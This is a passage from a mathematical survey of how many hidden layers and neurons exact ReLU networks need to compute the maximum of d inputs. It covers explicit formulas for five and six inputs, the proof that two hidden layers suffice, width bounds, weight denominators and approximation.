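| Integer weights | $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ | Haase, Hertrich and Loho |
| Decimal fractions as weights | at least $\lceil \log_3 d \rceil$ | Averkov and colleagues |
| Denominators are powers of $N$, and the prime $p$ does not divide $N$ | at least $\lceil \log_p d \rceil$ | Averkov and colleagues |
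| Creases only where two inputs are equal | at least order $\log \log d$ | Grillo, Hertrich and Loho |
| No negative weights after the first layer | $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ | Valerdi |

### Five numbers

Bakaev, Hertrich and colleagues (2025), in *Better neural network expressivity*, refuted the conjecture with an explicit formula for the maximum of five numbers:

$$2\,\mathrm{Max}_5 = Q + \sum_{i=1}^{4} P_i - \big(R_{13} + R_{14} + R_{23} + R_{24}\big) .$$

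Write $m_{ij} = \max(x_i, x_j)$ and $s_{ij} = x_i + x_j$. The nine terms are then

$$\begin{aligned}
P_1 &= \max\{2x_5,\; s_{12},\; m_{13} + m_{14}\},\\
P_2 &= \max\{2x_5,\; s_{12},\; m_{23} + m_{24}\},\\
P_3 &= \max\{2x_5,\; s_{34},\; m_{13} + m_{23}\},\\
P_4 &= \max\{2x_5,\; s_{34},\; m_{14} + m_{24}\},\\
Q &= \max\{2x_5,\; s_{12},\; s_{34}\},\\
R_{ij} &= \max\{2x_5,\; s_{12},\; s_{34},\; s_{ij}\} .
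\end{aligned}$$

Two hidden layers compute each term. For $P_1$, the first layer computes $\max(2x_5, s_{12})$, $m_{13}$ and $m_{14}$, and the second compares $\max(2x_5, s_{12})$ with $m_{13} + m_{14}$.

To check the formula, suppose that $x_5$ is the largest input. Then all nine terms equal $2x_5$, so the sum of five of them minus the other four is $2x_5$. If $x_1$ is the largest, $P_1$ equals $2x_1$. In $P_3$, $m_{13}$ equals $x_1$, so $m_{13} + m_{23}$ is the larger of $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + x_3$, and $P_3$ equals $R_{13}$. The other terms pair up in the same way, and the remaining cases follow by symmetry.

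| Largest input | Term that remains | Terms that cancel |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $P_1 = 2x_1$ | $P_2 = R_{23},\; P_3 = R_{13},\; P_4 = R_{14},\; Q = R_{24}$ |
| $x_2$ | $P_2 = 2x_2$ | $P_1 = R_{13},\; P_3 = R_{23},\; P_4 = R_{24},\; Q = R_{14}$ |
| $x_3$ | $P_3 = 2x_3$ | $P_1 = R_{13},\; P_2 = R_{23},\; P_4 = R_{14},\; Q = R_{24}$ |
| $x_4$ | $P_4 = 2x_4$ | $P_1 = R_{14},\; P_2 = R_{24},\; P_3 = R_{13},\; Q = R_{23}$ |

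On the input $(4, 1, 3, 0, 2)$, the four $P$ terms are $8, 5, 7, 5$, $Q$ is $5$, and the four $R$ terms are $7, 5, 5, 5$. The total is $30 - 22 = 8$, which is twice the maximum, $4$.

The terms have creases that $\mathrm{Max}_5$ lacks. Near the input $(4, 0, -10, -10, 2)$ the maximum is $x_1$, but eight of the nine terms equal $\max(2x_5, x_1 + x_2)$, so each has a crease where $2x_5 = x_1 + x_2$. Four of these terms have a plus sign and four have a minus sign, and the creases cancel. In a network with one hidden layer, neurons whose creases cancel must share a whole hyperplane. Among these nine terms, which ones cancel each other changes from region to region. For example, $P_3$ cancels $R_{13}$ where $x_1$ is the largest input and $R_{23}$ where $x_2$ is.

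The formula divides by 2, has creases away from the ties, and subtracts, so it violates each of the restrictions under which the conjecture holds at five numbers. By the bounds of the previous section, any formula with two hidden layers must do all three.

Bakaev and colleagues found the formula by cutting up the four-dimensional simplex. Planes can cut a tetrahedron into four pyramids, each with a rhombus as its base. Joining each pyramid to the simplex's fifth corner divides the simplex into four pieces. Each piece is the convex hull of a line segment and a rhombus, so two hidden layers can compute its support function. The terms $P_1, \dots, P_4$ come from the four pieces, and the other terms come from the faces that the pieces share.

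Cutting adds no layers because of an identity that holds whenever $A$, $B$ and $A \cup B$ are all polytopes:

$$h_{A \cup B} + h_{A \cap B} = h_A + h_B .$$

To see why, fix $x$ and suppose that $h_A(x) \ge h_B(x)$. Then $h_{A \cup B}(x) = h_A(x)$. The segment from a point of $A$ that maximizes $p \cdot x$ over $A$ to a point of $B$ that maximizes it over $B$ lies in $A \cup B$, so some point of the segment belongs to both sets. At this point $p \cdot x$ is at least $h_B(x)$, and it cannot exceed $h_B(x)$ because the point is in $B$. Hence $h_{A \cap B}(x) = h_B(x)$. A similar identity with alternating signs covers any number of pieces.

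Applying the formula recursively gives a network with $L$ hidden layers that computes the maximum of $3^{L-1} + 2$ numbers, so $\lceil \log_3(d-2) \rceil + 1$ hidden layers suffice for the maximum of $d$ numbers when $d \ge 4$.

### Up to twelve numbers by linear algebra

Bakaev and colleagues left open whether two hidden layers can compute the maximum of six numbers. Rueß and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, turned this into a system of linear equations and solved it for up to twelve. Their building blocks have the form

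$$\max\Big\{\sum_{(i,j) \in A} \max(x_i, x_j),\; \sum_{(i,j) \in B} \max(x_i, x_j)\Big\},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are lists of $k$ pairs of inputs and a pair may repeat an input. The first hidden layer computes the pairwise maxima, and the second compares the two sums. The task is to find coefficients with which finitely many blocks add up to $\mathrm{Max}_d$.

The first step is to replace each block by the sum of its copies over all reorderings of the inputs. We can do this because the maximum does not change when we reorder its inputs. These sums are also symmetric, so if they add up to the maximum when $x_1 \le \dots \le x_d$, they do so for all inputs.

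On sorted inputs the first layer becomes trivial, because the maximum of two inputs is the one with the higher index. With five inputs, for example,

$$\max\{\max(x_1, x_2) + \max(x_4, x_5),\; \max(x_1, x_3) + \max(x_2, x_3)\}$$

becomes

$$\max\{x_2 + x_5,\; 2x_3\} = 2x_3 + [\,x_2 + x_5 - 2x_3\,]_+ .$$

This has a kink where $x_2 + x_5 = 2x_3$. When the inputs are sorted, the maximum is $x_d$, which has no kinks. Each possible kink therefore gives one linear equation, which sets the kink's total coefficient to zero. Further equations set the remaining linear part equal to $x_d$.

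For five inputs and $k = 2$, a kink can occur only where the sum of two inputs equals the sum of two inputs between them in the order, which may be the same input. There are 15 such kinks and 131 different symmetric sums, so the system has far more unknowns than equations. One solution uses only three of the sums. The table shows how the systems grow.

| Inputs $d$ | Pairs in each list | Unknown coefficients | Kinks to cancel | Nonzero coefficients in the solution |
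|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 131 | 15 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 144 | 35 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 4,716 | 1,428 | 69 |
| 10 | 4 | 216,428 | 47,157 | 402 |
| 12 | 5 | 12,337,637 | 1,504,932 | 16,536 |

The lists cannot be shorter than those in the table. A sum of $k$ segments has dimension at most $k$, so the hull of two such sums has dimension at most $2k + 1$. The simplex cannot be written as a sum of lower-dimensional polytopes, even with negative coefficients, so $2k + 1$ must be at least $d - 1$.

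Rueß and colleagues solved the systems in exact rational arithmetic and checked the resulting formulas with a separate program. They stopped at twelve inputs because the system for thirteen exceeded their computing resources. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026) gives different formulas for five to eight inputs, found independently with a similar search.

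Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gives a formula for six inputs in which a reader can follow the cancellations. It places the inputs on the corners of a hexagon and uses only the maxima along the six edges and the six short diagonals, each of which skips one corner. Let $\mu_i$ be the maximum along the $i$-th edge. Then

$$12\,\mathrm{Max}_6 = 2\sum_{i=0}^{5} \mu_i + \sum_{k=1}^{39} s_k\,|F_k| ,$$

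where each $s_k$ is $1$ or $-1$ and each $F_k$ is a weighted sum of the twelve maxima with integer coefficients that add up to zero. Four of the 39 absolute values belong to each short diagonal, two with a plus sign and two with a minus sign. If the skipped corner has the largest of the three inputs concerned, the two edges that meet there have the same maximum, and the four absolute values cancel.

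The solution for twelve inputs also improves the bound for larger $d$. We divide the inputs into groups of six and start from a two-layer network of the same kind whose inputs are the group maxima. Each first-layer neuron compares two groups, which requires the maximum of at most twelve original inputs, so we replace it with a copy of the two-layer network for twelve. Each such step adds one layer and multiplies the number of inputs by six, so three hidden layers suffice for 72 inputs and four for 432.

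The depth in this bound, $\lceil \log_6(d/2) \rceil + 1$, still grows with $d$. Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two hidden layers always suffice, but thought even a bound growing more slowly than the logarithm was out of reach with current techniques.

### Every piecewise linear function

Three months later, Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers compute $\mathrm{Max}_d$ for every $d$, and hence, by the theorem of Wang and Sun, every piecewise linear function. If the target has rational coefficients, the weights can be rational too. They give two proofs. The more concrete one builds the simplex from pyramids over parallelepipeds, which they call paramids. If the apex is $a$ and the base is a sum of segments $[b_i, c_i]$, the support function is

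$$\max\Big\{a \cdot x,\; \sum_i \max(b_i \cdot x,\, c_i \cdot x)\Big\},$$

which needs only two hidden layers.

The proof is by induction on $d$. The simplex for $\mathrm{Max}_d$ has dimension $d - 1$. Suppose a combination of support functions of paramids equals the simplex's support function up to an error, where the error is a combination of support functions of polytopes with dimension at most $d - 2$. By the theorem of Wang and Sun, this error is a combination of maxima of at most $d - 1$ linear functions. Two hidden layers compute those maxima by the induction hypothesis, so the output layer can subtract the error. The proof therefore only needs to match the full-dimensional part.

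The first step enlarges the simplex by a factor of $d$ and shifts it to the set of points $y$ with $y_1 + \dots + y_d = 0$ and every $y_i \ge -1$. The hyperplanes $y_i = 0$ cut it into pieces according to the signs of the coordinates. The $d$ pieces with exactly one negative coordinate are shifted copies of the original simplex. Every other piece is a Minkowski sum of lower-dimensional simplices, so its support function is the sum of theirs, and the proof can ignore it. For $d = 3$, the enlarged triangle consists of three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms, which are sums of two segments.

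The second step covers the enlarged simplex with paramids that have their apex at the origin. There is one for each choice of a coordinate $v$, an ordering $\pi$ of the other $d - 1$ coordinates and a subset $M$ of the positions $2, \dots, d-1$ in that ordering. Take a point $y$ and let $t = -y_v$. The other coordinates, in the chosen order, are the steps of a walk from $0$ to $t$, since all coordinates add up to zero. The point belongs to the paramid if $t$ is between 0 and 1 and every position from the second on passes one of two tests:

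- at a position in $M$, the walk is between $0$ and $t$ before the step
- at any other position, the step goes down by at most $t$.

The paramid gets the sign $(-1)^{|M|}$. For a fixed $v$ and ordering, the signed count of the paramids containing $y$ is a product over the positions. A position contributes $1$ if only the second test holds, $-1$ if only the first holds, and $0$ if both or neither hold. Most walks therefore cancel. A walk that steps down from a level between $0$ and $t$ either passes both tests or falls below zero, and from there it can only go further down. The remaining walks go up whenever they are below $t$ and down whenever they are above it.

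Let $y = (-0.8, 0.5, 0.6, -0.3)$, $v = 1$ and $t = 0.8$. Two of the six orderings remain, with levels $0, 0.5, 1.1, 0.8$ and $0, 0.6, 1.1, 0.8$, and each contributes $-1$.

In general, only the $v$ with the smallest coordinate contributes. If $s$ coordinates are positive, there is exactly one thermostat walk for each pair of orderings of the positive and of the remaining negative coordinates. The signed count is therefore

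$$(-1)^{s-1}\, s!\,(d - 1 - s)! ,$$

which is the same at all points of a piece, apart from its boundary. The identity for cut polytopes carries this over to support functions. Only the $d$ copies of the simplex matter, and each has $s = d - 1$ and count $(-1)^d (d-1)!$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Max}_d = \frac{(-1)^d}{d!} \sum_{v, \pi, M} (-1)^{|M|}\, h_{K_{v,\pi,M}} + R ,$$

where $K_{v,\pi,M}$ are the paramids and $R$ is the lower-dimensional error. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, translated this proof into the proof-checking language Lean.

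Tallavarjula and Rastegar proved the theorem independently at about the same time. Zimmermann simplified the construction for the maximum, using pyramids that correspond to labelled trees and a formula that does not need the networks for smaller $d$. All known constructions for general $d$ have very wide second layers.

### Ridges that cancel

Almost all the paramids in this sum have ridges that the maximum lacks. The bound of Grillo, Hertrich and Loho exceeds two for large $d$, so every network with two hidden layers that computes $\mathrm{Max}_d$ for such $d$ has neurons with ridges away from the ties, and the output layer has to cancel these ridges.

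Because of this cancellation, the target's ridges alone don't imply that a third hidden layer is needed, although they do imply that a single hidden layer is not enough at any width. The bound from Turán's theorem counts first-layer neurons, so it still holds no matter what the second layer cancels.

### Why the networks have to divide

The construction of Brunck and colleagues divides by $d!$, and Averkov and colleagues showed that some such division is necessary. If a prime $p$ divides none of the denominators of the weights, $\mathrm{Max}_d$ needs at least $\lceil \log_p d \rceil$ hidden layers, which is more than two when $d > p^2$. So in a network that computes $\mathrm{Max}_d$ with two hidden layers, every prime below $\sqrt d$ must divide the denominator of some weight.

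| Inputs $d$ | Primes that must occur in the denominators |
|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 2 |
| 10 to 25 | 2, 3 |
| 26 to 49 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 1,000 | all primes up to 31 |

For a thousand inputs, any common denominator of the weights is therefore a multiple of $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 \cdots 31 = 200{,}560{,}490{,}130$. The construction is consistent with this bound, since $d!$ is divisible by every prime up to $d$. The other proof by Brunck and colleagues can divide by numbers of the form $2^k - 2$ instead of $d!$. These numbers also have the required primes as factors, because $p$ divides $2^p - 2$ for every prime $p$ by Fermat's little theorem.

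The denominators in the known formulas are larger than necessary. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, studies the smallest positive integer $m$ for which a two-layer network with integer weights computes $m \cdot \mathrm{Max}_d$. In general $m$ divides $(d-1)!$. For six inputs Cheng proved that $m = 2$, although the weights in the hexagon formula are multiples of $1/6$. For seven inputs $m$ is either 2 or 6, while the general result shows only that $m$ divides 720. The bound of Averkov and colleagues requires the factor 3 only for ten or more inputs, so it is open whether seven inputs need it.

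The depth bounds for restricted weights still hold, and they cover floating-point numbers, which computers normally use. A floating-point number is an integer times a power of two, so its denominator is never divisible by 3. No network with two hidden layers and floating-point weights computes $\mathrm{Max}_{10}$ exactly, even when evaluated without rounding, whereas Rueß and colleagues' network with general fractions does. For floating-point weights, the depth required to compute $\mathrm{Max}_d$ is known to within one layer. It is at least $\lceil \log_3 d \rceil$, and the networks of Bakaev and colleagues, whose denominators are powers of two, have $\lceil \log_3(d-2) \rceil + 1$ hidden layers. For a thousand inputs, the required depth is therefore seven or eight hidden layers, compared with ten for the tournament.

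*A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that finds an input at which a network too shallow for its weights fails to compute the maximum. For a fixed prime $p$ and a fixed number $L$ of hidden layers, the algorithm applies to rational networks with more than $p^L$ inputs in which $p$ divides no weight's denominator. The biases can be arbitrary fractions.

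## Which layers the width bounds constrain, and how tight they are

Two hidden layers can compute the maximum of any number of inputs, so at this depth only the widths $h_1$ and $h_2$ remain to be found. For the first layer, about $d^2/2$ neurons are both necessary and sufficient. For the second, the number of neurons in the best general constructions grows faster than exponentially in $d$, but no known lower bound grows with $d$.

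### The first layer

The network that Zimmermann calls the Caterpillar Net computes $\mathrm{Max}_d$ for every $d \ge 3$, and its first layer has width

$$h_1 = \frac{d(d-1)}{2} + d + 1 .$$

The first term comes from using one neuron $[x_i - x_j]_+$ for each pair of inputs. The other $d + 1$ neurons let the second layer recover the inputs. Two of them, $[x_1]_+$ and $[-x_1]_+$, give $x_1$. The remaining $d - 1$ are the reversed comparisons $[x_1 - x_i]_+$, which give the other inputs through $x_i = x_1 + [x_i - x_1]_+ - [x_1 - x_i]_+$.

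On the other side, Zimmermann cites a theorem from Shunqi Lu's preprint *Sharp closure thresholds for two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (September 2026). For $d \ge 4$ it gives

$$h_1 \ge \frac{d(d-1)}{2} - \left\lfloor \frac{4d}{3} \right\rfloor .$$

| Inputs $d$ | Lower bound from Mantel's theorem | Lu's lower bound | First layer of the Caterpillar Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 22 |
| 10 | 20 | 32 | 56 |
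| 256 | 16,256 | 32,299 | 32,897 |
| 1,000 | 249,500 | 498,167 | 500,501 |

The gap between the last two columns is about $7d/3$, which is less than half a percent of the width for a thousand inputs.

The proof with Mantel's theorem cannot reach this number, because comparing every pair within each half of the inputs already covers every set of three. Sets of four inputs give a stronger condition. For any four inputs and any one of them, say $x_4$, some first-layer neuron depends on $x_4$ and at least one of the other three, and on no input outside the four.

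To prove this, suppose there is no such neuron. We remove the biases as before, let $x_1, x_2, x_3$ vary over a unit cube far out in the positive region, and let $x_4$ vary over a long positive interval extending well beyond the cube on both sides. Very negative values of the other inputs again fix the state of every neuron that depends on them. The first-layer neurons that can still switch depend only on $x_1, x_2, x_3$, so the argument of each second-layer neuron has the form $G(x_1, x_2, x_3) + c\,x_4$. If $c \ne 0$, the neuron switches at one value of $x_4$, which moves by a limited distance as the other three inputs vary over the cube. A long enough interval therefore contains a value $a$ below the cube and a value $b$ above it at which none of these neurons switches.

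The network outputs $\mathrm{Max}_3(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ when $x_4 = a$ and $b$ when $x_4 = b$. When we subtract the first output from the second, the second-layer neurons with $c = 0$ cancel. At each of the two values, every other neuron is either entirely on or entirely off, so it contributes a weighted sum of first-layer outputs or nothing. One hidden layer could then compute $\mathrm{Max}_3$ on the cube, which is impossible.

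If every first-layer neuron depends on at most two inputs, then by the new condition each input lacks a comparison with at most two others. So at most $d$ pairs have no neuron, and $h_1 \ge d(d-1)/2 - d$. Zimmermann proves the same bound for networks in which every first-layer neuron compares two inputs by their difference. The output of such a layer does not change when a constant is added to all inputs, so the bound concerns networks with skip connections, which pass the inputs directly to the output. Skip connections add only an affine function, so the argument above covers them too.

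Neurons with three or four inputs can replace some of the two-input neurons. Suppose that input $j$ has $m$ partners with which it shares no two-input neuron. For any three of these partners, the condition requires a neuron that depends on $j$, on at least two of the three, and on nothing else. Divide each neuron equally among its inputs. Each missing pair then reduces the count for each of its inputs by $1/2$, while a three-input neuron adds $1/3$ to the count for each of its inputs and a four-input neuron adds $1/4$. If $m = 4$, there are four sets of three partners. A three-input neuron covers two of these sets and adds $1/3$ to the count for $j$, while a four-input neuron covers one and adds $1/4$. Covering all four sets therefore adds at least $2/3$, so the net reduction for $j$ is at most $2 - 2/3 = 4/3$. No other value of $m$ allows a larger reduction. Over all $d$ inputs, the first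 layer can have at most $4d/3$ fewer neurons than there are pairs, which is Lu's bound.

### Counting caterpillars

The second layer of Zimmermann's network is far larger. A caterpillar is a tree that consists of a path, called the spine, and leaves attached directly to it. To build a neuron, take one input as the apex, arrange all the others in a caterpillar, and direct every edge from a parent $p$ to a child $c$, starting from one end of the spine. If $e$ is the input at the other end of the spine, the neuron is

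$$\Big[\, x_e - x_{\text{apex}} + \sum_{p \to c} [x_p - x_c]_+ \Big]_+ .$$

With three inputs, the tree has a single edge, from $p$ to $e$. Since $x_e + [x_p - x_e]_+ = \max(x_p, x_e)$, adding $x_{\text{apex}}$ to the neuron's output gives $\mathrm{Max}_3$ exactly. With more inputs, a signed average over all caterpillars equals $\mathrm{Max}_d$ up to a lower-dimensional error, as in the construction of Brunck and colleagues. Their proof corrects the error with networks for fewer inputs. Zimmermann gives the resulting second-layer width as $2^{\Theta(d^2)}$. The Caterpillar Net instead corrects the error with variants of the same neurons, where any inner term $[x_p - x_c]_+$ may be replaced by $x_p - x_c$ or $0$. Each tree has $d - 2$ edges, so it has at most $3^{d-2}$ variants.

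The number of neurons before these variants is at most

$$C_d = \sum_{m=2}^{d-1} \binom{d}{m}\,\frac{m!}{2}\,(d-m)\,m^{\,d-m-1} .$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs on the spine. The factors count the ways to choose these inputs, to order them up to reversal, to choose the apex, and to attach each remaining input to the spine. For six inputs:

| Inputs on the spine | Spines | Choices of apex | Ways to attach the leaves | Total |
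|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 8 | 480 |
| 3 | 60 | 3 | 9 | 1,620 |
| 4 | 180 | 2 | 4 | 1,440 |
| 5 | 360 | 1 | 1 | 360 |

So $C_6 = 3{,}900$. The second layer has width

$$h_2 = 3^{d-2}\,C_d - d(d-1) + 2 ,$$

because $d(d-1)$ of the variants are plain comparisons of two inputs, which the first layer already supplies, and two more neurons pass the remaining terms to the output. For six inputs this gives $81 \cdot 3{,}900 - 30 + 2 = 315{,}872$ neurons, behind a first layer of 22. For ten inputs, $h_2$ is about 1.25 trillion, and for 256 inputs it has almost 700 digits. In general $h_2 = 2^{O(d \log d)}$. Zimmermann checked the construction in Lean, but computing the actual output weights is intractable for large $d$.

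### Six inputs with 58 neurons

The hexagon identity of Myrisiotis gives a much smaller network for six inputs, with widths 17 and 41. Since $|F| = 2[F]_+ - F$, each of the identity's 39 absolute values needs only one second-layer neuron. The leftover terms add up to a third of the sum of three edge maxima, and two more neurons pass this total through the second layer.

The first layer starts with one comparison for each of the twelve pairwise maxima in the identity, using $\max(x_i, x_j) = x_j + [x_i - x_j]_+$. The identity contains no maximum of two opposite corners, so if we leave out one pair of opposite corners, each of the twelve pairs includes at least one of the other four inputs, which can serve as $x_j$. The second layer then needs to recover only these four inputs. Two more neurons provide the first of them, and three reversed comparisons provide the others, which brings the first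 layer to 17 neurons.

The general formula thus overestimates the second layer's width at $d = 6$ by a factor of more than 7,700. Myrisiotis leaves the smallest possible widths open, but Lu's bound places the first layer's between 7 and 17.

Smaller denominators seem to require more neurons, at least in the known constructions. For example, Cheng's integer-weight network for $2\,\mathrm{Max}_6$ starts from a combination of 43,623 parallelepipeds, each of which becomes the base of a pyramid.

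### Why the graph argument misses the last layer

The first-layer bounds hold for every $h_2$, because their proofs end with an impossibility result that holds at any width. The proofs also don't use the values of the weights, so a first layer with one neuron for every pair meets every condition such a proof can impose, whether the second layer has 41 neurons or 315,872.

In deeper networks, the argument constrains every hidden layer except the last. The bounds for three or more hidden layers assumed equal widths, but the same steps work with different ones. Take three hidden layers, $d = 65{,}536$ inputs, and a first layer of 98,304 neurons, the width of the knockout tournament. Turán's theorem leaves a clique of at least

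$$\frac{65{,}536^2}{2 \cdot 98{,}304 + 65{,}536} = 16{,}384$$

inputs. The other two hidden layers must compute the maximum of these, so the second layer needs at least $16{,}384^2/4 - 16{,}384/2$ neurons, about 67 million. The third layer may have any width. When the first two layers are both much wider than the number of inputs they face, the condition is roughly

$$h_1^2\, h_2 \ge \frac{d^4}{16} ,$$

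so doubling the first layer reduces the requirement on the second by a factor of four.

### Exact networks of polynomial size

The tournament's number of neurons is polynomial in $d$, but it needs $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ hidden layers. We can reduce the depth by replacing each match between two numbers with a two-layer network that finds the maximum of a larger number $b$ of inputs. Each round then takes two layers and divides the number of candidates by $b$. With the hexagon network as the block, computing the maximum of 36 inputs takes four hidden layers of widths 102, 246, 17 and 41, while the tournament takes six layers of width at most 54.

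If the block size is fixed, the depth is proportional to $\log d$. This is also true of the recursive networks in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*. Depth that grows more slowly than $\log d$ requires blocks that grow with $d$. A Caterpillar Net for $b$ inputs has width at most $2b^{5b}$, which stays polynomial in $d$ if $b$ is about $\log d / (5\log\log d)$. The number of rounds is then of order $\log d / \log\log d$. Myrisiotis worked out such a family in the paper on witnessing duality and showed that the total number of digits needed to write down the weights is also polynomial.

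With a fixed number of layers, the same method gives networks of superpolynomial size. For $2k$ hidden layers we need blocks of about $d^{1/k}$ inputs, and their width dominates:

| Hidden layers | Width that suffices | Width that is necessary for large $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2^{O(d \log d)}$ | order $d^2$ |
| 4 | $2^{O(\sqrt d\, \log d)}$ | order $d^{8/7}$ |
| 6 | $2^{O(d^{1/3} \log d)}$ | order $d^{32/31}$ |

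The last column comes from Safran's hierarchy, which improves on the simple bound of $d$ only up to about $\log_2(\log_2 d)$ layers.

Nobody has found or ruled out a two-layer network of polynomial size for $\mathrm{Max}_d$. Myrisiotis reports that none of the three known general constructions is known to have polynomial total length. Brunck and colleagues need only polynomially many bits per weight, so the difficulty lies in the number of neurons rather than the precision of the weights.

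Myrisiotis also connects the question to logic. Some formal theories of arithmetic can prove that an object exists only if its length is polynomial in the length of the input. If a sound theory of this kind proved the theorem of Brunck and colleagues that two hidden layers suffice for every $d$, the proof would yield such networks with polynomial total length. A superpolynomial lower bound on total length would therefore rule out such a proof. One of these theories does prove the theorem for the maximum if we add an axiom that exponentially large numbers exist.

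### What a superpolynomial bound would need

A proof of a superpolynomial lower bound on size at this depth would have to show that the second layer needs superpolynomial width whenever the first layer has polynomial width. It would have to cover first layers whose neurons switch far from any tie between inputs, and second layers whose ridges cancel one another.

Counting the places where the second layer has to act gives too little. Near any point where exactly three inputs tie for the maximum, some second-layer neuron must switch, because otherwise the network would act there as one with a single hidden layer. But there are only $d(d-1)(d-2)/6$ sets of three inputs, so even a separate neuron for each would give only a cubic bound. One neuron can also switch at many of these ties. In the formula for five numbers by Bakaev and colleagues, the second-layer neuron

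$$\big[\,m_{13} + m_{14} - \max(s_{12},\, 2x_5)\,\big]_+ ,$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the larger of $x_i$ and $x_j$ and $s_{12}$ is the sum of the first two inputs, switches at six of the ten three-way ties. At the tie of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, for example, its argument is $x_3 + x_4 - 2x_5$.

There are exponentially many ties among sets of three or more inputs, but deriving a bound from them would require showing that a single neuron can handle only a few. The known arguments give no such limit because they don't distinguish between neurons that depend on the same inputs but have different weights.

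The results on denominators depend on the values of the weights, but they don't limit the number of neurons. We can rescale any network with rational weights and no biases layer by layer until its hidden weights are integers, which moves all the division into the output weights. A single common denominator for the output weights can have all the required primes as factors, however few neurons the network has.

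## Exact computation compared with approximation

The known general constructions that compute $\mathrm{Max}_d$ exactly with two hidden layers have very large second layers. If a small average error is allowed, $d$ neurons in the second layer are enough. The first layer still needs on the order of $d^2$ neurons, so the quadratic bound largely holds for approximation at this depth. For deeper networks, much less of the exact bound carries over to approximation.

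### Measuring the error

Safran and colleagues draw the input $x$ at random and measure the average squared error $\mathbb{E}\big[(N(x) - \mathrm{Max}_d(x))^2\big]$. Their lower bounds assume the uniform distribution on the cube $[0,1]^d$. Their constructions work for any distribution under which the largest absolute value among the coordinates of $x$ has a finite second moment and near-ties are rare, meaning that the probability that some two coordinates have a ratio within $\delta$ of 1 tends to zero as $\delta$ does. Independent Gaussian coordinates satisfy both conditions.

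The maximum of $d$ independent uniform random numbers on $[0,1]$ has mean $d/(d+1)$ and variance about $1/d^2$, so a network that always outputs $d/(d+1)$ has a mean squared error of only about $10^{-6}$ when $d=1000$. A useful approximation on the unit cube must do much better. Stretching the cube to $[0,R]^d$ multiplies mean squared errors by $R^2$, so a lower bound of order $d^{-c}$ on the unit cube becomes a constant lower bound on a cube of side $d^{c/2}$.

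If the first layer has fewer than $d$ neurons, the average squared error is at least $1/(120\,d^{4.5})$ for every depth and activation function. As in the exact case, the network is constant along some direction $v$. We can take $v$ to have length 1 and its largest coordinate in absolute value, $v_1$, to be positive, so $v_1 \ge d^{-1/2}$. Segments in this direction along which $x_1$ is the largest input and rises by $v_1/d$ fill a set of volume at least $1/(10\,d^{1.5})$. The network is constant on each segment, so its average squared error there is at least $v_1^2/(12d^2) \ge 1/(12d^3)$. Multiplying by the volume gives the bound.

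### One hidden layer

Safran and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons approximates $\max\{0, x_1, x_2\}$ on Gaussian inputs with an average squared error of order at least $n^{-4}$, up to factors logarithmic in $n$ and in the size of the weights.

The proof uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves. A neuron depends on its input only through one weighted sum $w \cdot x$, so all its waves travel in the direction $w$, apart from some blurring by the Gaussian distribution. In the space of frequencies, the neuron occupies a thin tube around a line. The maximum has waves in a full range of directions, and $n$ tubes cover too little of that range. The tubes thicken only logarithmically as the weights grow, so exponentially large weights make only a polynomial difference.

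The theorem applies to networks with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of width at most $d^{\ell}$, with weights at most exponential in $d$. If $d$ is large enough, every such network has error at least of order $d^{-c\ell}$ on the unit cube, where $c$ depends only on the activation function. Greater accuracy therefore requires more neurons if the weights stay within this limit.

### Two hidden layers and steep weights

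With two hidden layers, the width can stay fixed while the error goes to zero. For inputs between 0 and 1, the construction of Safran and colleagues simplifies to

$$N_\alpha(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \Big[\, x_i - \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} [x_j - x_i]_+ \Big]_+ ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a large number. The first layer compares the inputs in pairs and also passes on the inputs themselves, since $x_i = [x_i]_+$. The second layer has one neuron per input. Its argument starts at $x_i$ and loses $\alpha$ times the amount by which each larger input exceeds $x_i$. If $x_i$ is the largest input, it loses nothing and the neuron outputs $x_i$. If some other input exceeds $x_i$ by more than $x_i/\alpha$, the loss is greater than $x_i$ and the neuron outputs zero. The sum is therefore exactly the maximum unless another input comes very close to the largest one.

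Here is what happens close to a tie for two inputs and $\alpha = 100$:

| Inputs | Second-layer outputs | Network | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.49 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.498 | 0.5 and 0.298 | 0.798 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

At an exact tie the network outputs 1 for every $\alpha$, and if all $d$ inputs equal 1 it outputs $d$. Larger weights do not reduce these errors, but only shrink the part of the cube where errors occur. Two given inputs lie within $1/\alpha$ of each other with probability at most $2/\alpha$, so some pair does with probability at most $d^2/\alpha$. The squared error there is at most $d^2$, so the mean squared error is at most $d^4/\alpha$, and $\alpha = d^4/\varepsilon$ is enough to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. This bound is loose. For very large $\alpha$, nearly all the error comes from near-ties between the two largest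 inputs, and the mean squared error is only about $d/(3\alpha)$. By either estimate, the weights grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ and the width does not change.

The version for inputs of either sign has width $d(d+1)$. For inputs between 0 and 1, one neuron per pair suffices, because the second layer can form $[x_i - x_j]_+$ as $[x_j - x_i]_+ + x_i - x_j$. The two hidden layers then have widths $d(d+1)/2$ and $d$. For ten inputs, these widths are 55 and 10, compared with 56 and about 1.25 trillion for Zimmermann's exact Caterpillar Net. At this depth, all the known reductions in width from allowing an error are in the second layer.

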